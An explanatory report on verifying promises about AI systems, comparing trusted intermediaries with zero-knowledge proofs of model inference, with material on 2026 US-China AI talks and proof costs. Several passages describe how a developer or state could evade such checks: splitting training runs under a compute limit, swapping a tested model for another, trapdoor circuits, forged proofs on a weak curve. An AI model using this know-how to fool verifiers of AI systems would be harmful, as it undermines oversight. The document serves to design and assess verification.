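# Trusted intermediaries versus cryptographic proofs in AI verification

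## What has to be checked, and what does it mean to trust the checker?

AI verification means checking whether a company or a state keeps its promises about its AI systems. These promises may cover how large a model a company trains, what a state runs in a particular building, or which tests a model passed before release. The party being checked is the prover, and the party that wants the evidence is the verifier. In an agreement between two rivals, each usually takes both roles.

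There are broadly two approaches to AI verification. The prover and the verifier can agree on a trusted intermediary, a person or institution that sees the prover's secrets and reports only a conclusion. Or the prover can supply mathematical or hardware-based evidence, which aims to make the intermediary unnecessary. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, considers checks built into hardware particularly attractive where the parties struggle to find a third party they all trust. Rival states are often in that position.

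### Weights, fingerprints and conditions

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers run the model on huge amounts of data and gradually adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Training and inference use the same specialised chips. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it.

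Weights are too large and too valuable to pass around, so verification schemes lean on short fingerprints of them. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, commonly 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single weight gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string. A developer can use this to make a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes data without revealing it. The developer picks a secret random number *r*, joins it to the weights *w*, and publishes

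*c* = H(*w*, *r*),

where H is the hash function. The random number matters when outsiders could guess the hidden data. If a company committed to a bare "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. Months later the developer can show *w* and *r* to an inspector, who recomputes *c* and so learns that the file has not changed since the day of publication. Whether it was the right file on that day is another matter, and no hash can settle it.

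The verifier also has to express what it wants to know as a predicate, a yes-or-no condition precise enough for a computer to check. "This training run used at most 10²⁶ arithmetic operations" can serve as one, once the parties have agreed how to count operations and where one run ends and the next begins, but "This model is safe" is too vague. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify, because the methods for reading a model's inner workings are still inadequate. It thinks outsiders can check, now or soon, how much computing power a developer has, where the hardware is, what it is being used for, where training data came from, and whether the developer followed a testing protocol.

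### Three claims an agreement might rest on

Suppose several companies or states agree to hold back the training of more powerful models while they continue to serve existing ones. Each would need to show that its large data centres are doing only permitted work. The hardware engineering firm Amodo gives "This site only runs inference" as one example of such a claim in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. (Amodo builds verification equipment, so its optimism about the field deserves some scepticism.) The claim is hard to check from outside because a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are training a model or running inference.

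An agreement might instead require that outside experts test each model before anyone uses it. The verifier needs to know that the model a company serves is the one the experts tested. A company could submit a cautious version in March and serve a more capable one in April. Commitments help because the testers can record the fingerprint of the model they tested. Someone still has to check that the outputs later received by users, or by the company's own researchers, come from the model with that fingerprint.

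The most demanding of the three is that no training run exceeded a limit. A common rule of thumb puts the work of training at six operations per weight for every token, a token being a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. A model with one trillion weights that learns from 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations,

which breaks a limit of 10²⁶. If the developer stops halfway, saves the weights and calls the remainder a new run, each half needs only 6 × 10²⁵. Both halves pass unless the predicate counts inherited work. And the word "no" in the claim enlarges the job enormously. To show that one run stayed under the limit, a developer can produce the records of that run. To show that no run went over it, the developer has to account for every chip that could have taken part in one.

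*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes a harder case, in which developers will be able to spread a large training run over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. Small sites would then need watching as well as large ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that a cheat could more simply rent computing power in another country.

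### Showing enough without showing everything

Without a rival's cooperation, states can still use satellite images to see what it is building and intelligence services to follow its purchases of chips and electricity. Harack and colleagues accept that such methods reveal the broad outline of a rival's activity but argue that they do not reliably show which computations its machines perform. Checking the computations requires the prover's cooperation, which exposes information the prover has good reason to hide.

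Checking any of the three claims directly would expose sensitive information. To find out which model a company serves, a verifier could ask for the weights, run them and compare the outputs, but would then possess the model. To confirm that a site only runs inference, a verifier could read everything that passes through it, including customers' private questions and perhaps a military's. A full inventory of chips and their locations, which the training limit seems to require, would also help an attacker choose targets. Researchers call this the transparency-security tradeoff. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges it most acute where even basic facts, such as location or computing capacity, could reveal something of strategic value.

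Harack and colleagues assume that agreements cannot reduce the problem of secrecy by leaving out sensitive systems. They expect armies and intelligence agencies to use AI for secret work, some of which a future treaty may have to cover in detail. They call the tradeoff between secrecy and verification the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

The usual response is to check only a few agreed claims. The prover reveals what bears on those claims and withholds the weights, the training data, the customers' data and the layout of everything else. Experts disagree about how well this can work between hostile states. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computations cannot be verified today but probably could be after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports a much wider range of expert opinion on hardware-based checks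 between states, ranging from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Harack, Trager and two of their co-authors sat on the expert roundtable that informed the Board's brief, so the two documents are not fully independent. The brief does not name the experts who think such checks are impossible or give their reasons.

### Five questions to put to any check

Whether the checker is a person, a chip or a piece of mathematics, a reader can ask the same five things about the result.

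1. Correctness: did the checker carry out the check properly?
2. Binding: did the checker examine the real thing?
3. Completeness: did anything stay out of view?
4. Secrecy: did the prover's secrets stay secret?
5. Relevance: did the check test the property that matters?

An example from accounting shows how different these are. A manufacturer wants to buy parts on credit, and the supplier will agree only if the manufacturer owes its banks less than 10 million euros. The manufacturer won't show the supplier its books because they contain its prices and customers' names. Both agree to use an accountant, who spends a week with the books and reports only that the manufacturer owes its banks 8 million euros.

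The accountant may have added wrongly or taken a bribe to report a low number, and the supplier cannot tell from the figure alone. Most people have this worry about correctness in mind when they ask whether an auditor is trustworthy. But the manufacturer may also keep a second set of books for visitors. Even an honest and skilful accountant would then produce a worthless figure, because nothing ties it to the real business. Auditors guard against this by writing directly to the manufacturer's banks.

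Genuine books can still be incomplete. If a subsidiary took out a loan and recorded it elsewhere, the accountant has to look for it even though nothing in the supplied material points to it.

The manufacturer bears the risk to secrecy, because the accountant now knows its customers' names and could sell them to a competitor. Even the honest report reveals more than necessary, because it gives an exact figure when "below 10 million" would have answered the supplier's question. The supplier also asked the wrong question. It asked about debts, but it cares about being paid in ninety days, and a company with modest debts and an empty bank account will not pay.

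At each of these points the parties rely on a trust assumption, something that must be true for the check to be reliable but that the verifier or the prover cannot test for itself. Trusting the accountant involves several such assumptions, which differ between the two sides. The supplier relies on the accountant to be honest and thorough, while the manufacturer relies on the accountant to be discreet. Engineers call a method trust-minimizing if it is designed to need as few of these assumptions as possible. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. It could in principle replace both the accountant's arithmetic and the accountant's discretion, but it would not expose the second set of books.

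The same questions apply to a data centre whose owner says it only runs inference. The checker has to read the records of the chips' work correctly, and the records have to come from those chips. The owner must not be training models in another hall or on rented machines abroad. Customers' prompts and the model weights have to stay private. Relevance is the difficult question here, because a site that only runs inference could still help build the next model by producing answers used to train it.

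### The political setting in 2026

For most of its short history, this was a subject for specialists. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems design their successors. They did not ask anyone to slow down now.

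The statement, which the blog thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, implies a need for verification, though it does not use the word. Its signatories reason that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Each would therefore want evidence that the others were slowing too. Nolan reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that could supply such evidence, and one signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, called for "credible, verifiable international coordination". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. By a count that thezvi quotes, about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, with well-known researchers heavily represented.

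During Donald Trump's visit to China in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Chinese commerce ministry's spokesperson said a first exchange took place during the September trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two sides agreed to set up a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to the Chinese account, the next round was due in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

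It is uncertain whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said their meeting would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), in The Straits Times, described plans that included sharing methods for testing models. Two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

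Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. They started from very different positions. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews's *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention a separate session of the dialogue or any way to check the promise.

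That promise would be among the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. The incident channel doesn't provide verification either, because it carries only what the sender decides to report. Sharing test methods could do more, because two governments that measure models in the same way are closer to agreeing on what a predicate should contain.

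They would also need people able to do the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that an earlier dialogue, which opened in Geneva in May 2024, collapsed mainly because its staff were generalist diplomats and security officials who had neither technical capacity nor authority over the most advanced models. According to the paper, neither government has yet built an institution that has both.

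## What does a zero-knowledge proof establish about an AI model?

A customer sends a question *x* to an AI company and receives an answer *y*. The customer wants evidence that the answer came from the model the company advertises, but the company refuses to hand over the weights. A zero-knowledge proof can provide that evidence without revealing the weights.

The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, *c* = Commit(*W*). With each answer, it then proves that it knows weights *W* for which

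Commit(*W*) = *c* and *y* = *f*(*W*, *x*).

The function *f* is the sequence of multiplications and other operations the model uses to turn weights and a question into an answer. Both sides know *c*, *x*, *y* and *f*, but only the company knows *W*.

The proof has to show that the company knows weights that match the fingerprint and produce the answer. Showing only that such weights exist would establish almost nothing. The fingerprint is far shorter than a file of weights, so an astronomical number of other files share it, and for almost any answer, some of those files would produce it. But the company has no practical way to find any of them, so if it knows weights that meet both conditions, they are the ones it committed to.

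A proof system needs completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier. Soundness means that a prover with a false claim almost never convinces the verifier, and designers often aim for a failure chance of around 1 in 2¹²⁸. When the claim is that the prover knows suitable weights, designers also require that someone who could run and rewind a successful prover could extract such weights from it.

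Cryptographers define zero knowledge using a simulator, a program that receives *c*, *x* and *y* but not the weights, and produces fake proofs that nobody can tell from real ones. A verifier can therefore learn nothing from a real proof that it couldn't learn from a fake one, which contains nothing secret. The simulator can do this without undermining soundness because it is allowed to choose the verifier's random questions in advance, which a real prover cannot do.

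A zero-knowledge proof does not reveal the model's weights, but a competitor can still collect thousands of the model's answers and train an imitation on them. Each proof also ties only one answer to one committed file of weights, so it does not establish which model the company runs for users who don't ask for a proof.

### From a model to arithmetic

AI chips mostly calculate with rounded decimals. Proof systems use whole numbers, which they keep below a large prime *p* by taking the remainder after division by *p*. So before proving anything, the developer multiplies each weight by a fixed factor and rounds to the nearest whole number. With a factor of 256, a weight of 0.73 becomes 187.

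The proof is about this rounded copy, which will occasionally answer differently from the original. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that a provider need only reproduce a disputed output within accuracy bounds. Chatbots also choose each word partly at random, so the statement being proved has to fix the random numbers. Otherwise a provider could try different numbers until it got a convenient answer.

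The developer next writes out the equations that a correct run must satisfy, which cryptographers call a circuit. A language model mostly multiplies large grids of numbers, or matrices, which proof systems can check quickly. Other steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, are harder to express as addition and multiplication. For those, the prover can show that each input and its output appear together in a table both sides agreed on beforehand. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) combines such tables with fast matrix checks to prove that complete replies from two language models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3, were computed correctly.

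A language model writes one token at a time, each depending on those before it. But South and colleagues point out that once the reply exists, the provider can prove all its tokens in parallel.

### Checking a product without redoing it

In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check a matrix product. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]].

A prover says that the product of matrices A and B is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The verifier picks two random numbers, say *r* = (2, 3), and checks whether A(B*r*) equals C*r*, which avoids multiplying A by B. Here B*r* = (28, 38), so A(B*r*) = (104, 236). C*r* is also (104, 236), so the verifier accepts. If the prover had written 51 in place of 50, C*r* would be (104, 239), and the verifier would reject.

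Freivalds' check misses a wrong product only if the random numbers happen to cancel the error. In this example, the error of 1 is multiplied by the second random number, so the check misses it only when that number is zero. If the verifier draws each number from *p* possible values, the chance of accepting any wrong product is at most 1 in *p*, or about one in two quintillion for a prime near 2⁶¹. For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the check takes 300 million multiplications, while computing the product in the ordinary way takes a trillion.

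The prover must not know *r* before it fixes its answer. If it knew that *r* would be (2, 3), it could cheat by replacing the bottom row (43, 50) with (46, 48), which also gives 236.

Freivalds' check requires the verifier to see both matrices, so it can't be used when one of them holds the secret weights. Many proof systems therefore use the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single random point. In the example, the entry 50 is the sum 3 × 6 + 4 × 8. The line *a*(*t*) = 3 + *t* gives the two numbers from A at *t* = 0 and *t* = 1, and the line *b*(*t*) = 6 + 2*t* gives the two from B. If *g*(*t*) is the product of the two lines, the claim becomes *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 50, and the two sides proceed as follows.

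1. The prover sends the formula *g*(*t*) = 2*t*² + 12*t* + 18.
2. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 18 + 32 = 50.
3. The verifier picks a random value, say *t* = 5, and computes *g*(5) = 128.
4. The prover shows from its commitments that *a*(5) = 8 and *b*(5) = 16, and the verifier checks that 8 × 16 = 128.

To claim 51, a cheating prover has to send a different formula, such as 2*t*² + 13*t* + 18. That formula passes the second step but gives 133 at *t* = 5. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two values of *t*, so the verifier would have to be very unlucky to pick one where they match.

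For longer rows, the parties repeat the procedure, and each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. Real systems first combine all the entries of a matrix product using random factors, so that one run covers the whole matrix. The last step needs a more elaborate commitment than a single hash, because the prover must be able to open it at a chosen point without showing the rest. To keep the weights secret, the prover also uses random numbers to mask the numbers it sends.

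### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

In the proofs described so far, the verifier has to be present to ask random questions. A record of the exchange convinces only the verifier, because an outsider might suspect that the two sides agreed on the questions beforehand. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed that the prover hash everything it has already sent and use the result as the verifier's next question. Changing a message changes the question unpredictably, so the prover cannot tailor the message to the question.

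The exchange then becomes one file that anyone can check at any time. In a treaty with many members, each could check the same file on its own computers. Cryptographers call such a file a SNARK if it is short and quick to check, or a zk-SNARK if it is also zero-knowledge.

The convenience of the Fiat–Shamir method has two drawbacks. First, a cheating prover can retry in private as often as its computers allow, whereas a live verifier would notice the first failure. A one-in-two-quintillion chance of success per attempt is low enough when a live verifier is watching, but not when the prover has a large data centre and a few months. The second drawback is theoretical, because proofs that the method is secure generally treat the hash function as perfectly random, which no real hash function is.

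### Scores, audits and training runs

Since *f* can be any computation, the same method can prove much more than a single answer. South and colleagues used it in 2024 to prove a benchmark score, a model's result on a standard set of test questions. The provider keeps *W* private but publishes its fingerprint, runs the model on public questions, and produces a proof for each output. Another proof can combine these and reveal only the final score. Later, a user who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that it came from weights with the same fingerprint.

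Such a challenge checks only one answer, but many random challenges can detect occasional cheating. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 1 percent of its answers, the chance that 500 random challenges would all miss it is less than one in a hundred. This assumes the provider cannot predict which answers the user will pick.

A provider must decide how much to publish. Competitors can learn from the model's outputs if the provider releases them all, but if it releases only the total score, nobody can later check the outputs for anything else. South and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system whose overall accuracy hides much better results for white and male faces. A proved score also does not rule out that the developer trained the model on the test questions.

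*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which a developer commits to its training data as well as its model's weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An outsider can then ask a question about the hidden data, such as whether it contains a particular copyrighted work, and receive an answer with a proof. The paper demonstrates this on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems.

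In early work on proofs of training, Garg and colleagues showed in 2023 how to prove that a dataset has certain statistical properties, that a model was trained on that dataset, and that the same model answered every query. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, a summary by one of the researchers (Policharla, 2024), presents the method as a way to give regulators answers without giving them access. But the method handled only logistic regression, a statistical technique far simpler than any language model.

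In an early demonstration, *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) proved that an output came from GPT-2, a model from 2019. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which can prove that a reply came from a model with 400 billion weights, though doing so takes considerable computation.

### What the parties still have to trust

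A proof removes the need to trust the prover's word, but several trust assumptions remain inside the mathematics and the software.

Every practical zero-knowledge proof system assumes that some mathematical problem is too hard for a cheat to solve. Many older systems rely on elliptic curves, algebraic structures in which certain operations are easy to perform but apparently very hard to reverse. Others need only a good hash function. Newer ones rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard, but cryptographers trust them because years of attempts to solve them have failed.

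Some elliptic-curve systems also need a setup ceremony. Someone generates a secret number, uses it to create public parameters, and then has to destroy it, because anyone who keeps a copy can forge proofs. To reduce this risk, many people can each contribute a share of the secret, and the result is safe if at least one of them destroys their share. This suits hostile states, because each can contribute a share and then has to trust only itself. Hash-based systems usually need no ceremony.

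Even a well-run ceremony depends on correct instructions. Ciobotaru, Peter and colleagues (2025) begin their short history of failures in zero-knowledge systems with a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash. A mistake in the published procedure for generating Zcash's parameters would have let an attacker create coins from nothing. It went unnoticed from the currency's launch in 2016 until 2018. The developers saw no sign that anyone had exploited it, but this was hard to rule out entirely because the transactions were secret.

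The circuit must also match the model. A proof shows that the prover satisfied the circuit's equations, and if the programmer left one out, the prover can satisfy the rest with invented numbers. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes such an omission in a code library for OpenVM, a system that proves the execution of ordinary programs. The library accepted a value from the prover without fully checking it, so a dishonest prover could make false equations appear true. OpenVM's underlying proof system was sound, and OpenVM's developers have since corrected the library.

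General-purpose AI models had earlier reported many supposed flaws in OpenVM, none of them exploitable. The auditing firm's own AI tool found the real flaw after more than nine hours, and human experts then confirmed it. Chaliasos and Pham note that two provably secure components can be insecure when combined. A verifier that reviews a circuit piece by piece may therefore miss flaws in how the pieces interact.

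Anyone who relies on a proof also has to trust the program that checks it. FlashProve comes with two such programs, a fast one for daily use and a slow one written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The team used Lean to prove completeness, soundness and zero knowledge for the protocol, and the two programs agreed on every test proof. According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anthropic still does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so a person has to compare them.

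The software that generates FlashProve's proofs has no such formal backing. A bug in it cannot make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights, so the risk falls on the developer.

Machine-checked proofs also rely on assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports development of the Ethereum blockchain, found four explicit axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof, in the Lean proofs for a system called SP1. If one of them is false, the proofs that depend on it no longer establish their theorems.

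### Which proofs did the discoveries of 2025 and 2026 weaken?

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that the gap between real hash functions and perfectly random ones can matter in a standard proof system, which applies sumcheck layer by layer and then uses the Fiat–Shamir method. For every hash function, the paper constructs a circuit for which a cheating prover can produce an accepted proof of a false statement. It also shows how to rewrite any circuit so that it computes the same thing, but a cheating prover can get a false proof of a chosen output accepted.

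Who writes the circuit therefore matters for AI verification. Testing a circuit the prover supplied would not reveal the trap, because the circuit gives the right answer to every input.

In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2025) considered the vulnerable situations "highly contrived" but accepted that the result makes general security proofs for Fiat-Shamir impossible. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the problem to variants of two other well-known systems, Spartan and Aurora, in cases where a program generates the statement and a cheating prover controls that program. Fenzi, who also worked on FlashProve, proposes computing the first hash from the finished statement instead of from the program. Neither paper affects live proofs in which the verifier chooses its own random numbers, so two governments that distrusted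 Fiat-Shamir could use live proofs instead.

In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a way to halve the effective key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. The discovery breaks no common method of proving AI outputs, because HAWK is not a proof system and relies on a different lattice problem from those that lattice-based proofs generally use. But it weakens the argument that failed attempts to break a cryptographic scheme are evidence of its security, since HAWK had survived two years of expert review and the model found the weakness in 60 hours.

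In September, PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* that researchers had used Claude to factor a 270-digit number. Few proof systems depend on the difficulty of factoring, and those that do use much larger numbers. Systems built on elliptic curves, hashes or lattices do not depend on factoring.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October mattered more for theory than for working proofs. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI disproved it, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The security of common proof systems does not depend on the hypothesis, but on a particular hash function or curve resisting attack at a particular size. One can translate an attack on a hash function into a 3-SAT puzzle, but the puzzle has many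 thousands of variables, and the refutation does not by itself show that solving it would be faster than guessing.

A weak elliptic curve has undermined zero-knowledge proofs already in use. On 6 December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation warned that cryptography used by privacy applications was vulnerable to today's computers, according to Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*. It advised users of Tornado Cash, one such application, to withdraw their money, but said the blockchain itself and ordinary wallets were safe. Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, identifies the curve as BN254.

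Many zero-knowledge systems use that curve, including Groth16 and common versions of PLONK, two of the best-known designs. So does the standard version of ezkl, the toolkit South and colleagues used for their benchmark proofs, so a new score proved that way would now be poor evidence. FlashProve is unaffected because it relies on hash functions. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose them with protection against quantum computers as a stated benefit.

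A weakness in the elliptic curve that a proof system uses harms the verifier more than the prover. It may let a dishonest prover forge new proofs, but in systems such as Groth16 the secrecy of old proofs does not depend on the curve, so a developer's published proofs would not expose its model's weights. Old proofs also keep some value as evidence if the verifier can show that they existed before anyone could forge them.

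Ethereum's developers had already planned to move away from elliptic curves when Ethereum researcher Justin Drake warned that AI might soon expose weaknesses that can be exploited without a quantum computer (EconoTimes, *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months*, 2026). In November, Ethereum Foundation researchers compared five hash functions for the new design and recommended Keccak-256. They turned down BLAKE3, which is faster to prove, partly because cryptographers had studied it less (Danga, *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*, 2026).

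The parties to an AI agreement could also avoid relying on a single assumption. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *LayerZero Adds Hash-Based Proving to Jolt Pro* that the company LayerZero now offers both a hash-based and a lattice-based way of producing proofs. A verifier that demanded one proof of each kind for the same claim would be safe from a breakthrough against either, but the prover would have to do the work twice.

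## What do proofs cost for the largest models?

A proof takes far more computing power than the calculation it verifies. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) give several reasons in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. AI chips have special circuits for multiplying numbers of 8 or 16 bits, but proof systems work with whole numbers of 31 to 256 bits and until recently didn't use those circuits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. Solberg (2026) counts about 600 billion numbers in *Sable* that the prover must commit to when a model with 32 billion weights processes 16,384 tokens. These numbers don't fit in the memory of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models.

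Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. FlashProve can handle it partly because Maverick is a mixture of experts, which means that each token passes through only about 17 billion of those weights. Razzaq explains that the prover's work grows with this smaller number. FlashProve also loads the weights one layer at a time, so it can run on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU whose memory is too small for the whole model. The host computer needs nearly 300 GB of its own memory.

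### One commitment, then a proof for each request

The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. One commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Each batch of proofs reveals a few masked values from the committed file, and the masks can hide the weights only until a certain number of values have been revealed. After that, the provider has to make a new commitment.

The provider can answer users at normal speed and produce the proofs later, in batches. Proving a batch of 24 requests, each 1,024 tokens long, takes a little under four minutes, or about 110 tokens a second. Proving a single request takes about a minute, or 17 tokens a second. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, only one earlier system had proved this model, and it needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

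The verifier downloads a 6.5 MB fingerprint once, then a proof of about 19 MB for each request. Pogorelec reports that checking a proof takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor using 24 threads and 21 seconds using one. The verifier doesn't need a GPU or the model's weights.

Anthropic compared proving answers with generating them in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. A provider that wanted to prove every answer would therefore need 70 to 95 GPUs for each one that serves users.

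Developers have their own reasons to pay for some proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that developers would like to know if an insider had tampered with the model they serve. It describes proofs of which model version is running as technically feasible and commercially useful.

### What one FlashProve proof covers

The figure of 110 tokens a second counts all the tokens the prover works through, including the user's question. But by default, each proof checks only one token, the one that follows a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. A batch of 24 proofs therefore checks 24 tokens in just under four minutes. This description comes from Solberg, who works for MoonMath.ai, the developer of a rival system called Sable, though Solberg also acknowledges FlashProve's advantages over Sable at some length.

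FlashProve's default check tests whether the token was the one the model scored highest. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that chatbots usually make. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. Neither setting can reveal that a provider cut a reply short, for example by deleting a warning from the end, because the rest would still pass as a complete reply.

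The limit of 1,024 tokens is severe too. It allows about 750 words for the question and answer combined, while programmers routinely give AI models entire code libraries. A longer text also requires more computation per token, because a language model compares each token with those before it. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four sequences of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds to prove one sequence of 16,384, although the total was the same. A sequence of 32,768 tokens exhausted the 96 GB of memory on Solberg's GPU.

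FlashProve proves a whole-number version of Maverick. This version's first-choice token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions on two sets of test passages. Such differences don't necessarily make the answers worse. Sable's whole-number version of one model differed from the original at nearly 14 percent of positions, but for two other models, Solberg found that the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Anthropic ran no such tests on FlashProve's version.

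The disagreement causes more trouble for verification, because if a provider serves the ordinary model and later tries to prove its answers with the whole-number version, some honest answers will fail. The provider can avoid this by serving the whole-number version to users as well, but it runs more slowly. Solberg's program for doing so took 1.9 seconds for work that ordinary software finished in about 1.1.

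### From 13 billion weights to 400 billion

In 2024, the state of the art was zkLLM, which proved a model with 13 billion weights. It took 986 seconds to commit to the weights and then 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens. The figures below, from Solberg, Razzaq, and Xia and colleagues, show how long some leading systems take to prove one token.

| System | Model | Weights | Hardware | Seconds per token |
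|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 | 13 billion | one A100 GPU | 0.39 |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | 124 million | processor, no GPU | 0.34 |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | one H100 GPU | 0.019 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 0.023 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion (17 billion per token) | one H100 GPU | 0.009 |

Solberg calculates that FlashProve takes about a fiftieth of zkLLM's time per token and per weight in use. Some of that gain comes from newer chips. The systems also prove different things, so the table is a poor guide to which is best. DeepProve covers a whole reply but has only handled very small models. The figure for Attestable comes from its maker's blog.

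Sable proves more than any other large-model system whose details Solberg compares. Its proof covers every token of the reply and the point where the model stopped. If the model makes random choices, the proof also shows that they follow from a random number the provider did not pick. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the same work in Solberg's own program, and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens at public GPU prices.

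But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable's proofs suit open models, or an auditor who is allowed to see the weights. FlashProve is better for a rival state checking a secret model, even though it proves a narrower statement.

Sable's proofs are also large, at 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens, which would be a nuisance if dozens of treaty members each had to download thousands of them. One remedy, called recursion, is to send a smaller proof that a verifier would have accepted the large one. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) used recursion on a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek and obtained constant-size proofs. Solberg has built only part of what Sable would need for recursion.

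### Checking a sample

A verifier rarely needs a proof of every answer. Suppose a fraction *p* of a provider's answers come from a model it promised not to use. One random check misses the violation with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of catching the provider at least once is therefore

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one answer in a thousand breaks the promise, 3,000 checks have a 95 percent chance of catching the provider. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 can prove about 9,300 requests a day, each 1,024 tokens long, so 3,000 proofs take about eight hours. For a company with hundreds of thousands of such chips, this is a negligible share of its computing capacity.

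The formula assumes that a check always exposes a bad answer, but checking a single token often won't, because two models frequently produce the same next token. If the forbidden model's token differed from the approved model's only a fifth of the time, the verifier would need about 15,000 proofs, which would still take one GPU less than two days.

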